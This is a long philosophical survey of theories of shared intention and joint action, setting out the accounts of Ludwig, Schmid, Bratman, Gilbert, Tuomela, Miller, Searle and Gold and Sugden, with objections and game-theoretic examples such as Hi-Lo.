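On the distributive reading of "We sang," each of us was the sole agent of a separate singing. On the collective reading, there was one singing, and all of us, and nobody else, were its agents. Speakers add "together" to show that they mean the collective reading.

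On Ludwig's account, "we" amounts to "each of us" on both the distributive and the collective readings of a sentence. The account still keeps the group, because the "us" in "each of us" picks out the people in question. In *Actions and Events in Plural Discourse*, Ludwig (2017) accepts that groups exist and distinguishes them from sets, since a group of boxes can weigh 250 kilograms and a set weighs nothing. But he never treats the group as the agent. Membership in the group determines whose actions count, and only the members act.

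One rival to Ludwig's analysis is that the verb is ambiguous, with one sense for individuals and another for groups. Ludwig answers that "They lifted the piano together and individually" sounds normal, whereas using one verb in two senses produces a joke, as in "He bored a hole and his audience." Another rival is that the pronoun is ambiguous and names a group agent on the collective reading. That theory has trouble with "They carried the piano upstairs and got a cookie as a reward," which can mean that there was one carrying but each of them got a cookie. If "they" named the group throughout, the group would have got a single cookie. On Ludwig's analysis, "each of them" comes after "there was a carrying" and before "there was a getting of a cookie", which gives the right result. A defender of group agents could suppose that the speaker leaves out an "each", but Ludwig does not need to.

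Some verbs, such as "surround", seem to require a group as their subject, but Ludwig points out that an amoeba can surround its food and that the elastic comic-book hero Mr. Fantastic could presumably surround a house. People hear only the collective reading of "They surrounded the house" because they know that an ordinary person cannot surround a house alone.

The later version of the analysis also distinguishes the event from what each person does to bring it about. Booth shot Lincoln with a gun and pulled the trigger with his finger. If the analysis treated the shooting and the pulling as one item, it would follow that he shot Lincoln with his finger. Similarly, when several people lift a piano, each moves their own arms to bring about one event, the piano going up.

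Ludwig allows that people can be agents of an event by causing it, or by doing part of what it consists of, as chess players do with their moves. This may count too many people as agents, since someone who merely orders the building of a pyramid helps to cause it but doesn't build it with the labourers. Ludwig suggests that a person who contributes only through others takes part if the builders' joint plan gives him or her a directing or coordinating role, as it would an architect. That sounds right, but it means the truth of "we built it" can depend on people's plans as well as on what they physically did.

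### From "we sang" to "we intend to sing"

One might expect the collective reading of "we intend to sing" to be that there is one intention which each of us has. Ludwig rejects this. In his analysis the intending is always individual, and the two readings differ in what each person intends:

> Distributive: (each *x* of us)(*x* intends that *x* sing)
>
> Collective: (each *x* of us)(*x* intends that we sing)

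Here "we sing" is itself read collectively, so each of us intends that there be one singing whose agents are all of us and nobody else.

Ludwig then finds that this is not quite enough. Suppose that two colour-blind painters each intend that they paint a house red, but each believes that the other wants it green. Each secretly fills the other's can marked "green" with red paint. Both have the intention in the formula, and even the same plan, but neither would think it true to say, "We intend to paint the house red." They lack an intention to follow a shared plan.

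Ludwig supplies it in his final formula. For us to intend to sing together, each of us must intend, by following a plan that he or she has as a result of this intention, to bring it about that we sing together by following one plan that each of us has as a result of each so intending. The shared plan can be very general, for example that each will coordinate with the others as needed. The painters do not meet this condition, because each intends to deceive the other. The formula does not mention obligations, and unlike Gilbert and Bratman, Ludwig does not require common knowledge.

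### What the grammar settles

On Ludwig's analysis, sentences about what people do together can be true because of what individuals do. This removes one argument for group entities, that "we" must name the agent in "we sang" because "I" names the agent in "I sang". Gilbert could accept this analysis of "We blocked the doorway" without giving up anything important, since she does not think a joint commitment creates an additional agent.

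The case is weaker for "we intend". Ludwig observes that "We intend to build a boat together" is natural, whereas "We together intend to build a boat" sounds odd unless "together" modifies "build". He takes this to confirm that people do not recognise a shared state of intending. But English does allow several people to be in other states together, as in "We jointly own a boat". Ludwig himself grants that "The boxes weigh 150 kg" can be about the boxes collectively, with no hidden "each". So grammar allows "We are committed" to be true of two people together.

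Ludwig's further reason is that, as a conceptual truth, two agents cannot share a state of intending any more than a state of consciousness. That may be right, but it repeats the singularist assumption on which his analysis of "we intend" relies. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also assumes in his 2016 book, *From Individual to Plural Agency*, that the logical and conceptual resources of our talk about social life fit the phenomena. Even on that assumption, a workable paraphrase shows only that speakers can do without a plural intender.

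Gilbert's main argument starts from norms, such as Harry's inability to release himself from the library plan. Ludwig's conditions can all hold while each person remains free to drop their own intention. Ludwig does not see this as a defect, because he agrees with Bratman that obligations accompany some shared intentions without being part of what makes them shared. The logical form of "we intend" cannot settle the dispute between Gilbert and Ludwig, because they disagree about whether an account of shared intention has to explain those norms.

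### Schmid's stronger plural subject

Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks a plural subject requires more than Gilbert says it does. In 2014 he argued that people form one through a shared self-awareness. Zahavi (2018) quotes and criticises his argument at length in *Collective intentionality and plural pre-reflective self-awareness*.

Schmid adapts an old argument about individuals. A woman who recognises a face in a mirror as hers must already know something about herself that the face matches. If she learned that by observing herself too, she would have needed still earlier self-knowledge to recognise what she observed. To stop the regress, many philosophers suppose that people have pre-reflective self-awareness, an awareness of their experiences as their own before they reflect on them. Schmid thinks the same is true of "us". He argues that the circularity objection to joint commitment applies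 to all communication, so people cannot first become a "we" by talking, agreeing or declaring themselves a group. They must already have a sense of their attitudes as *ours*, and in his view this awareness constitutes a plural self.

Schmid reverses Gilbert's order of explanation. For Gilbert, Gina and Harry become a plural subject by expressing their readiness to each other. Schmid argues that they could not express anything to each other without already having a sense of "us". Joint commitment comes later, from the pressure that plural self-awareness puts on people to make their attitudes cohere. In *We, Together*, Schmid (2023) holds that there is no substantive "we", just as there is no substantive "I", but he requires a unity of awareness between people that Gilbert's theory does not.

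Schmid's model is the phenomenologist Max Scheler's example of a father and mother standing beside the body of their child. Schmid interprets Scheler as saying that the parents have one grief, not two similar ones. In 2009 he softened this by distinguishing who has a feeling from whose feeling it seems to be. There might be two griefs if one counts the people who have them, but only one if one counts by how the parents experience it. By 2014 he doubted that the two questions can be separated so neatly, which, as Zahavi notes, makes his claim about what exists considerably stronger.

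Zahavi doubts that even Scheler thought the parents had a single grief, since Scheler also wrote that the process of feeling is given to each parent separately. In Schmid's own example, a composer is exuberant, an oboist is contented and a listener is delighted after a successful performance of a symphony. Schmid wants to say that they share one joy, which each feels differently. Zahavi objects that this separates the joy from each person's experience of it, as if it were an object that they perceive from different sides. The point of pre-reflective self-awareness was that people do not relate to their own experiences in that way.

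Zahavi's other main objection is that singular and plural self-awareness are not equally basic. Schmid suggested that children may become aware of themselves as group members first, and through that as individuals. The developmental evidence seems to go the other way. Newborns can distinguish touching themselves from being touched by something else, and children recognise themselves in mirrors at about 18 to 24 months, but they begin to favour their own group only at around three or four years. A child might have some sense of "us" before showing this bias. Still, many of the philosophers on whom Schmid draws believe that every conscious experience includes awareness of it as one's own. If so, a being can have singular self-awareness without the plural kind, but not the reverse. Schmitz mentions the related difficulty of seeing how people could create a real subject by being aware of it.

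These objections count against a single shared feeling and against putting "we" before "I", but they do not show that people who act together lack a sense of the activity as theirs. Zahavi agrees that a theory of "we" should account for that experience. The harder question for Schmid is how such a sense begins. He allows that two people may team up spontaneously, act from a common perspective and part for good within a minute. Zahavi asks why they came to share that perspective, but Schmid's theory rules the question out, on the grounds that any answer would presuppose a "we" or start a regress. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), Zahavi's later book *Being We* instead treats communication between "I" and "you" as crucial, and holds that even religious and national communities would have been impossible without it.

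## Bratman's alternative: individual plans that interlock

Bratman thinks people can share an intention without a joint commitment and without being aware of themselves as a plural self. They need the ability to plan, which each already uses alone, and plans that refer to one another in the right way. He begins with what planning requires of a single person.

### What a plan requires of one person

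The traveller who plans to visit a sister in Boston leaves some details open because people have limited time and attention for planning and often know more later. Bratman names three requirements for someone with such a partial plan: means-end coherence (settling on the means in good time), consistency (having only plans that, as far as she knows, she could carry out together) and stability (not reconsidering without new information).

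These norms are stricter for intentions than for goals. Bratman pointed out this difference, and Velleman (1997) illustrates it in *How To Share An Intention* with an academic who applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year. She knows she can't have both. She can sensibly aim at both and let the institutions decide, but she can't sensibly plan to take up both. Unlike a goal, an intention settles a question that is up to the person who has it.

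Someone who follows these norms can organise a task that lasts for months. Bratman conjectures that two people who follow the same norms can organise a task together, if their intentions have suitable social content. He doesn't think that everyone who can plan can do this. There might be creatures who plan well alone and are good at anticipating one another, but never share an intention.

### The trip to Boston

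Bratman first asks what a shared intention does. When two people intend to paint a house together, their intention coordinates their actions and plans and gives them a framework for bargaining over matters such as the colour. He then looks for a set of individual intentions that would do the same things.

In his main example, two people share an intention to travel together to Boston. Call them Nora and Paul. Bratman thinks they share this intention if five conditions hold:

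1. Nora intends that they travel together to Boston, and so does Paul.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do so.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of sub-plans that mesh, and by way of responding to each other in ways that keep the trip on course.
4. Other things being equal, each person's intention will persist if, and only if, the other's does.
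5. All this is largely out in the open, so that each can find it out from the evidence.

Butterfill's *Planning for Collective Agency* (2016) shows why the first condition is not enough. Two gangsters draw their guns at the same moment, and each says to the other, "Let's walk!" Each intends that the two of them walk, and they do walk, but each is forcing the other. The second condition rules out this case. Nora cannot consistently intend both that Paul come through his own intention and that he come because she has thrown him into the trunk of her car.

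Sub-plans mesh if there is some way of carrying out both, even if they differ. If Nora plans to leave in the morning and Paul plans to fly, their sub-plans mesh as long as there is a morning flight. If Paul instead plans to take the night train, they do not mesh. The third condition requires only that Nora and Paul intend their sub-plans to mesh, not that they have already resolved such conflicts.

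The fourth condition can hold for several reasons. The trip may be no fun alone, or each may need the other's help to board the plane. They may also have exchanged promises, which would give each a moral obligation to continue as long as the other does. Bratman treats promises as one possible source of this interdependence, so he does not build obligations into the conditions.

Suppose Paul cannot manage his luggage. Nora intends that they both get to Boston, partly through Paul's own participation, and she believes that he will not get there without help. Helping him is therefore a means to something she intends. If she keeps her intention but knowingly leaves him with the bags, she is incoherent, just as a solitary traveller would be who intended to fly to Boston but never bought a ticket. Consistency also rules out taking the last seat on the plane for herself. The same demands apply to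 Paul's treatment of Nora. Neither has to like the other or want the trip for the same reason.

This derivation is the most impressive part of Bratman's theory, because it explains helpfulness through norms that apply to someone planning alone. But Nora is under this rational pressure only while she keeps the intention. If she has good reason to drop it, she can rationally leave Paul at the kerb.

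### A trip that two strangers could also take

If "travel together" already meant travelling with a shared intention, the first condition would presuppose what Bratman wants to explain. He therefore gives the phrase a neutral meaning, on which two strangers who happen to be on the same plane also travel together. The rest of the structure distinguishes Nora and Paul from the strangers.

Schmid thinks Bratman's account is still circular. The lecture notes *Joint Action Lecture 03* quote his example of two people who jointly intend to meet for lunch. Neither normally forms the further intention that they meet for lunch. One of them might intend to phone before noon, or that they go to the Japanese restaurant, but only because they already intend to have lunch. Schmid concludes that intentions about what "we" will do presuppose a shared intention and so cannot constitute it.

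A case of Butterfill's shows that a person can intend that a group do something without first sharing an intention with the others. Ayesha, a commuter, knows that everyone else will crowd into an elevator and that it will break if she gets in too. She can intend that she and the others break it, although they have no such intention. Schmid may still be right that people who have arranged a lunch rarely think "I intend that we have lunch".

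The neutral reading is easier to find for some activities than for others. Two strangers can be on the same plane without intending to travel together, but Bratman also wants to explain conversations, and it is hard to describe a conversation without implying that the speakers mean to have one.

### Can two people each settle what they will do?

Velleman found a different problem in the first condition. If Nora intends that they go to Boston, she treats the question of whether they will go as settled. But the answer is partly up to Paul, and it seems she cannot settle it without leaving him nothing to decide. When both have such intentions, Velleman objects, they need "more discretion than there is to go around".

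Dividing up the task does not help. If two people moving a heavy sofa each decide to lift one end, neither has settled whether the sofa will leave the floor, only what happens at his own end. Both may have the goal of lifting the sofa, but Velleman finds that unsurprising, because any number of people can have the same goal. He wants to know how two people can jointly decide one question.

Velleman's own solution starts from Searle's account of intention as a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. Velleman argues that such a representation need not be in anyone's head. For example, a man in an armchair wants to go for a walk but feels lazy. He says, "I'm going out for a walk," and then goes, because he would rather walk than have said something false. His statement causes the walk and represents itself as causing it, so Velleman counts the statement itself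 as an intention. Two people can make such a statement together, as a couple can tell a story that one starts and the other finishes. One says, roughly, "I will if you will," the other says the same, and together they have said that they will. Each person's condition is that the other be willing, not that the other act, so neither has to wait for the other to move first.

Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, argues that conditional intentions of this kind settle nothing. If each person has the intention only when the other does, Nora and Paul are stuck in the same way as Phyllis and Claire. Roth thinks that putting the "if" inside what each of them intends does not help. He compares this with intending to give someone $1,000 unless you snap your fingers in the next minute. You can avoid paying by snapping your fingers, so it is hard to see what you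 have committed yourself to. Similarly, if Nora drops her intention, Paul will drop his. The condition in hers then fails, and she has done nothing contrary to what she intended.

Bratman's conditions avoid this difficulty because the intention in the first condition has no "if" in it. Nora intends that they go. Her intention would end if Paul's did, but that is a separate fact about it, and she still violates the norm of stability if she abandons it for no reason.

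Bratman also uses the interdependence to answer Velleman. Nora can be confident that if she intends the trip, Paul will intend it too, partly because she does, and that their two intentions will then normally get them to Boston. So she can regard her own intention as settling whether they go. Paul still controls his own intention and could decide against the trip, but Nora has good grounds to expect that he won't. He can think about her in the same way, and both can be right, so on this view more than one person can settle the same question.

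Velleman saw this answer before his own article appeared. He wrote in a footnote that Bratman had refuted the objection, and that he was leaving it in only because Bratman had quoted and discussed it. He still held that attributing "we" intentions to each person only restates the problem, though in a form that Bratman had shown how to solve.

Roth is less satisfied, because he thinks predicting what a partner will do is a poor basis for acting together. In his example, a man wants to attend a protest with a friend who would never get around to going. He suggests lunch downtown and a film a few hours later, and correctly predicts that they will come across the protest and that the friend will join in. The man intended all along that they join it, but Roth denies that this intention was a commitment to a shared activity.

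He also argues that the predictions are circular. Before Nora can rely on Paul's intention, she has to judge that it will be effective. It will be effective only if she also intends the trip, so she has to predict her own intention before she can form it, and by then she has nothing left to decide. Roth concedes that Bratman's subtler version escapes this criticism. Nora needs to know only that *if* she intends the trip, Paul will too, so she can decide without first predicting her own intention. The protest does not meet Bratman's conditions either, since the friend did not know of the plan and had no intention for it to depend on.

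### Could the conditions hold between enemies?

Bratman's conditions fail if people can meet them all without sharing an intention. Ludwig describes two gangsters in Miami, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other plans to lure him to a certain deserted lot. Their plans mesh until they arrive there, and then each intends to put the other in the trunk of his car. They do not share an intention to go to New York, so intending that *some* of their sub-plans mesh cannot be enough.

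Bratman requires participants to intend that all their sub-plans mesh, but Ludwig thinks this is too strict. Sue and Jake intend to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. Through a misunderstanding, Jake starts further round than Sue thinks, so he paints less than half and she paints more. They have still painted the house together intentionally. Ludwig also mentions saboteurs who share an intention but cannot respond to one another, because they are under orders not to make contact during a mission. Neither case refutes the claim that Bratman's conditions are sufficient for shared intention. But small misunderstandings are common, so Ludwig wonders how much ordinary cooperation those conditions cover.

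Butterfill's published case against sufficiency concerns two women in a moving car. Ayesha and Beatrice each have one wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel, and they are so evenly matched in strength that neither can steer alone. Ayesha wants them both to die. She intends that they drive over a cliff, and plans to make Beatrice cooperate by pulling a gun on her. A jolt throws the gun out of reach. Then Ayesha realises that Beatrice, whose thoughts mirror hers, also intends that they drive over the cliff. Ayesha still intends that they do it, but now by way of both their intentions, and Beatrice comes to intend the same. All this is common knowledge between them.

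Butterfill contrasts Ayesha and Beatrice with Thelma and Louise, the friends in the film who escape the police by driving off a cliff together. Thelma and Louise plainly act together, whereas Ayesha and Beatrice each treat the other's intention only as a substitute for the gun. Butterfill doubts that this mutual exploitation can amount to acting together in the same sense.

He applies the conditions in the form Bratman gave them in the 1990s and sets interdependence aside as a detail. Adding that condition would probably not exclude the case. With the gun out of reach, Ayesha has no other way to get the car over the cliff, so she would have to give up her intention if Beatrice gave up hers. They would also have to respond to each other's steering.

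Bratman's best reply is probably to accept that the two women share an intention. He allows people to share one for different reasons. Two neighbours who detest each other can still rebuild a wall together, even if each would have preferred to make the other do all the work. Butterfill says his case is not decisive, and in the lecture notes he writes that he used to think it was a counterexample but is no longer sure.

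The notes offer another case, in which two people try to steer a ball by tilting a table that each can tilt along only one axis. One intends that they make the ball hit a red square, the other that they make it hit a blue cross, and each intends to succeed partly by way of the other's intention. They are not acting together, because they see each other's intentions only as constraints to work around or opportunities to exploit. Another pair, Beatrice and Baldric, happen to have the same target, but neither makes any use of this fact. They meet Bratman's conditions, but Butterfill argues that the coincidence cannot turn two separate projects into a shared one.

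This is an ingenious argument, but Beatrice and Baldric are hard to imagine. Each knows what the other intends, so it is obvious to both that they are after the same thing. If they respond to each other in pursuing it, and would plan and bargain about it when necessary, they seem to have what Bratman wants a shared intention to provide. Otherwise, it is doubtful that they meet his conditions.

Butterfill suggests in *Joint Action Lecture 04* that commitments to each other might supply what these pairs lack. That would favour Gilbert, but he has found no positive reason yet to include such commitments in the account. In *Question 9*, an essay question for students, he cites Björn Petersson's earlier attempt at a counterexample, which involves smashing a window, and comments that nobody has yet succeeded in publishing one. The sufficiency claim has held up well so far, though partly because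 it is unclear whether people in borderline cases should count as acting together.

### Young children and others who do not plan

Bratman's conditions look too complicated for young children. They require each person to have intentions about the other's intentions, and both people must be able to know this. A child who helps someone carry a toy box across the room seems to be acting with that person, but probably has no such thoughts.

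Bratman replies that the complicated contents may be implicit. People may consciously intend simply that they do this together, yet still be disposed to keep track of one another's intentions and to react with an "oh darn it!" when they notice that they have got in the other's way. These dispositions may justify attributing the more complex intentions to them. He adds that his conditions are only sufficient, so shared intention might involve other psychological mechanisms in other cases.

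The first reply does not help with a child who cannot yet plan at all. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow points out that intentions, as Bratman understands them, belong to agents who organise their lives over time. Small children, many other animals and adults with certain neurological disorders pursue goals over short periods, and may have memories and expectations, but plausibly do not plan in this sense. Asarnow imagines a series of agents who have beliefs and desires but no plans, and gradually adds other capacities, such as understanding what others believe and want, and a liking for doing things with them. He argues that if people who meet Bratman's conditions act together, so do some of these agents. Their cooperation is equally shared, although it does not extend over time.

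Bratman already allows something similar for individuals. As Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) note in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, he accepts that someone can act intentionally because of beliefs and desires alone, without a separate intention. He could say the same about two people, but this would weaken the last step of his argument. His conditions show at most that planning is enough for acting together, so he appeals to inference to the best explanation to conclude that people actually rely on it. If children can cooperate by simpler means, adults may sometimes do so too, for instance when two people grab a falling tray.

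### Which theory adds less?

Bratman's main argument for his theory over Gilbert's is that it is more economical. He thinks there is a "deep continuity" between acting alone and acting together, and that Gilbert breaks it by introducing a new concept, a new kind of state and new norms. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, argues that Bratman has no clear advantage on any of the three.

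Smith first observes that the two theories require much the same behaviour. In both, the parties must find a way to work together towards their goal, persist through difficulties and help when necessary. The theories differ over why the parties must do this. Gilbert holds that they owe it to one another, but she also holds that a person who decides alone to do something owes it to herself to do it. So her norms for two people are continuous with her own norms for an individual, though not with Bratman's norms for an individual.

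Smith then argues that shared intention, as Bratman describes it, is a new kind of thing. In ordinary thought, someone who has an intention also has related beliefs and desires. If Nora and Paul together had an intention in the ordinary sense, they would also have such beliefs and desires together, and Bratman denies that shared intentions require this. What they share therefore functions like an intention but is not one. Bratman could reply that "shared intention" is only a convenient label for his conditions. He would then avoid introducing a new kind of thing, but the shared intention would explain nothing that the conditions do not already explain.

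Smith thinks Bratman will more plausibly say that the new kind has no new ingredients, since familiar individual attitudes are enough to produce it. But Gilbert can reply that an agreement, which is also familiar, is enough to produce a joint commitment. Smith admits that Bratman's conditions describe what a shared intention consists of, whereas an agreement brings a joint commitment about. Smith compares being jointly committed to having promised. Someone in that state made a promise and has not since kept it or been released from it, and nobody complains that philosophers cannot list what the state is made of.

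Gilbert thinks that an agreement is itself a joint commitment, so the comparison with promises shows that joint commitment is familiar, but not that it is made of anything simpler. Bratman, by contrast, can still claim to have analysed shared intention into simpler elements. Whether this makes his theory more economical depends on whether economy means postulating fewer unfamiliar things or leaving fewer things unanalysed.

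Bratman's advantage over Searle is also in dispute. Petersson, in *Bratman, Searle, and Simplicity. A comment on Bratman, Shared Agency*, asks whether Searle's we-intentions have to be different in kind from ordinary intentions. If they do not, Searle's theory need not postulate more kinds of things than Bratman's. Petersson also objects that Bratman's way of avoiding circularity leaves him with a weaker notion of collective action.

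Smith argues that the real difference between Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts is how easily people can get out of a shared intention. On Bratman's account, either party can end it by ceasing to intend the activity, while Gilbert's joint commitment normally lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to end it.

### Two firms that build creatures

Gilbert turned this difference into an objection in a 2021 debate with Bratman at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. The debate was published the following year. Bratman often uses a method he calls creature construction, in which a philosopher imagines building an agent step by step to see what each capacity adds. Gilbert imagines a customer named Dee who wants to buy human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps, play string quartets and, in their free time, play together nicely. Two firms compete for the order.

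The Bratman firm offers creatures that meet the five conditions. Dee notices that each creature's intention will persist only while the other's does, but that the creatures keep control over their own intentions. As she understands ordinary intentions, anyone can cancel one by changing their mind. So either these "intentions" are something new, or a creature halfway up the steps may see something more attractive and leave. The firm offers to add a moral sense but cannot guarantee the results, since a creature might adopt Ayn Rand's philosophy and decide it was free to quit at any time.

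The Gilbert firm offers creatures that can make joint commitments and understand what these involve. Dee worries that the creatures will live in fear of rebukes. The firm assures her that they don't have to rebuke each other, and will help or encourage a struggling partner when that works better. She signs with the Gilbert firm.

The story shows a difference between the theories, but it makes Bratman's creatures look less reliable, and Gilbert's more reliable, than they are. If one of Bratman's creatures quits on a whim, it violates the norm of stability, and neither creature will often be tempted to quit if each needs the other to get what it wants. One of Gilbert's creatures can also walk off, as Harry could have gone to the cinema. The joint commitment would still give it a reason to come back and give the others standing to complain, but would not stop it from leaving. Besides, the fact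 that joint commitment would give Dee the more reliable workers she wants does not show that cooperation consists of it, any more than the usefulness of written contracts shows that every agreement is written.

In his reply, Bratman does not dispute that people often feel bound to one another in the way Gilbert describes. He argues that the ordinary idea of acting together has two "faces". One is a rough understanding of what happens when people act together, which his conditions are meant to model. The other is a rough understanding of what they normally owe one another. He thinks Gilbert builds the obligations from the second into her account of the first. He would keep the two separate, because any claim that people have such obligations needs a moral or other normative defence, and his explanation of how the quartet keeps time does not. Obligations can still support the plans, for instance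 when Nora keeps to the trip because she has assured Paul that she will.

Bratman also points out that he and Gilbert have much in common against Searle, who places a primitive we-intention in each person's head. Bratman and Gilbert both think that people who act together must also stand in some practical relation to one another, and that common knowledge alone does not supply it. Gilbert holds that this relation always includes obligations between the parties, though not necessarily moral ones. Bratman thinks it consists of interlocking and interdependent intentions, and that moral obligations are only one of the things that can keep those intentions in place.

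## Other ways to do without joint commitment

On Bratman's theory, Nora intends the whole trip to Boston, although half of it is up to Paul. Some individualists avoid this difficulty by having each person intend only their own part. Searle instead gives each person a special kind of intention, and a few economists and philosophers examine how people reason their way to their intentions.

### Intending one's part

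Tuomela and Miller (1988), in *We-intentions*, set out an influential theory of the first kind. (This is Kaarlo Miller, not the Seumas Miller who devised the chocolate machine.) They ask what it takes for one member of a group to have a "we-intention" to do something with the others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their answer, she must:

1. intend to do her part of the joint action;
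2. believe that the conditions for its success hold, which include the others doing their parts;
3. believe that the members of the group mutually believe this.

In an example of Searle's, Jones and Smith make a hollandaise sauce, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. On this theory Jones need only intend to stir, which he can settle by himself, and he can leave the pouring to Smith. Velleman's worry about two people settling one question therefore doesn't arise. The theory's conditions also mention only ordinary intentions and beliefs.

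Searle answered with a case about business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, that people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to pursue his own interests and thereby to do his part in helping humanity. Each believes that his classmates will do the same, and that they all believe this of one another. They seem to meet the three conditions, but they go their separate ways, and it is implausible that they are helping humanity together.

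The difficulty is that "part" has two senses. In a thin sense, a person's part is whatever he does that contributes to the result. The graduates then qualify. If Jack's part in a walk with Sue is to walk at a certain pace, he also qualifies, even if he intends both to do that and to trip her up. In a richer sense, Jack must intend to walk at that pace as his part in something he and Sue do together. This excludes a Jack who intends to trip Sue, and probably the graduates, but it uses the idea of doing something together, which the theory was supposed to explain.

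Tuomela later replied that he had never meant to reduce we-intentions to anything simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes the analysis as a way to "elucidate the irreducible notion of we-intention". People who are about to act together already have in mind the joint action and their parts in it, so he thinks the analysis can mention these without vicious circularity. His position is consistent, and the analysis may still be informative. But it no longer offers the reduction that Searle attacked, and it gives no new argument to someone who doubts that individual attitudes are enough.

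Seumas Miller's theory also avoids special intentions. His *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls we-intentions of Searle's kind neither desirable nor necessary, and explains joint action by "collective ends". A collective end is one that several people each have and that they achieve through what all of them do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these ends are not intentions. John and Mary, in their locked hotel rooms, each insert a key with the aim that both keys go in. Like the academic who applied for two posts, they can each have an aim without treating the outcome as settled. The theory also implies that Jack is not acting jointly with Sue if he trips her, because someone whose end is that they both complete the walk has no reason to stop her.

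The graduates are a harder case for Miller. Each may have the end that humanity prospers, and expect their combined actions to achieve it. Miller could reply that these graduates would pursue their own interests whatever their classmates did, so their supposed common end explains nothing about their behaviour. That seems right for most of them. If some would stop if the others did, he could accept that they act jointly, as he accepts that John and Mary do. His notion of joint action would then cover many cases that neither Gilbert nor Searle would call acting together.

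### Searle's we-intentions

Searle concluded from such cases that the intention people have when they cooperate cannot be reduced to "I intend" plus any set of beliefs. On his view, Jones has an intention he would express as "We are making the sauce by means of my stirring." This "we" intention is basic, and Jones's intention to stir derives from it.

This leaves the question of how an intention about what *we* do can move Jones's arm. Searle (2007) answers by extending his account of individual action, on which a person who fires a gun by pulling the trigger has one intention that covers both. Suppose I push a car with a flat battery while you sit in the driver's seat and let out the clutch. I intend that we start the engine by means of my pushing. This intention causes me to push, which moves the car and helps to start the engine. In a duet, by contrast, my playing the piano is part of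 the performance rather than a cause of it. In both cases one intention covers the collective goal and my individual contribution, and it moves my body by causing that contribution.

I take it for granted that you will do your part, but I don't need to know your intentions in detail. A lineman in American football can block for a pass without knowing which routes the receivers will run. This is an advantage over theories that require people to keep track of one another's plans, since most members of an orchestra or a building crew know little about what many of the others are doing.

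Searle also holds that the structure of a person's intentions does not depend on whether his beliefs about the world are true. A man may push a stalled car believing that he is helping a stranger push it, when the stranger is only stretching against it. Searle thinks this man has the same we-intention as someone who really has a partner, even if he is hallucinating both the stranger and the car. Searle's view is therefore anti-reductionist, because we-intentions are not made of I-intentions, but it is also individualist, because each we-intention belongs to a single person and could exist if nobody else did.

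Ludwig finds it unclear what state this is. Jones is not the group, so it is puzzling that "we intend" should describe something in Jones alone. Any intention he has should be reportable in a sentence that begins "Jones intends". Ludwig therefore suggests reading Searle's formula as "Jones intends that we make the sauce". This reading makes sense of the formula, but it puts the "we" in what Jones intends, so a special kind of intending looks unnecessary.

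In a chapter in the same volume as Searle's, Gilbert objects that his account describes something other than what people mean by "we intend". The dancers in the park would say that they have one intention, to converge on a certain spot, whereas Searle gives each dancer a separate one. If a member of an orchestra tells a confused colleague, "We are playing Beethoven's Ninth," she is describing what they are all doing, not her own state of mind. A listener who says "They are playing Beethoven's Ninth" reports the same fact. Gilbert also doubts that the same kind of mental state accompanies every sincere "we intend", because people can come to say it through rehearsal, misunderstanding or a dream. In some cases the speaker may only have a belief about what the group intends.

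Gilbert and Bratman agree that Searle leaves out how the people are related. If I intend that we spend the afternoon at the beach, and you intend that we spend it working in the library, we share no intention. Matching contents would not be enough for a shared intention, since two people in different cities might each hallucinate the other and "intend" that they push the same car. Bratman would explain the failure by saying that neither person's intention responds to the other's or depends on it, while Gilbert would say that neither has expressed anything to the other that could commit them both.

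Searle could say that he was describing what goes on in each person's mind, and that sharing an intention requires further facts outside it. This protects his claim about we-intentions but leaves him without an account of those further facts, which are what Gilbert and Bratman disagree about.

Tuomela's later theory tries to say more about the connection to a group. He distinguishes attitudes people have as private persons (the "I-mode") from those they have as group members (the "we-mode"). In *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, he gives three criteria for the we-mode: acting for a group reason, collective commitment, and a collectivity condition, on which the members succeed or fail together. Hakli and Mäkelä's *Planning in the We-mode* (2017) explains that an ideal "we-moder" acts only for the group's reasons, even against private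 motives, and that the group has intentions only because its members attribute them to it. Ludwig argues that individual attitudes could satisfy all three criteria. A review of Tuomela's *Social Ontology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his mixture of reduction and irreducibility inherently unstable.

### Asking what we should do

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, think that all these theories start too late, with intentions people have already formed. They test the theories on the Hawk-Dove game, in which two people want the same resource. If both offer to share, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other backs down, the one who demands gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets −5. Suppose everyone knows that by custom the first player demands everything and the second backs down. This pattern is an equilibrium, like the one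 between the companions and the Stranger on Fifth Avenue.

Each player also intends his own action, expects the other's, and knows that the other expects his. So the players appear to meet the core of Tuomela and Miller's conditions, though one of them is only giving in to the other. Tuomela and Miller restrict their theory to "joint social actions", and Searle says we-intentions involve cooperation towards a collective goal. Gold and Sugden object that these additions rely on the notion that needs explaining. They think Bratman's early papers do better because he requires people to be disposed to help each other, but they think he still leaves this responsiveness largely to intuition.

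Their alternative comes from work on "team reasoning", which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed to deal with puzzles in game theory. The simplest of these is Hi-Lo. Two players separately choose High or Low, and receive these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

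Both players do best if both choose High, but this choice is hard to derive from the usual assumption that each player makes the best reply to what she expects the other to do. If Player 1 expects High, her best reply is High, which gives her 2 instead of 0, but if she expects Low, it is Low, which gives her 1 instead of 0. Both (High, High) and (Low, Low) are therefore equilibria.

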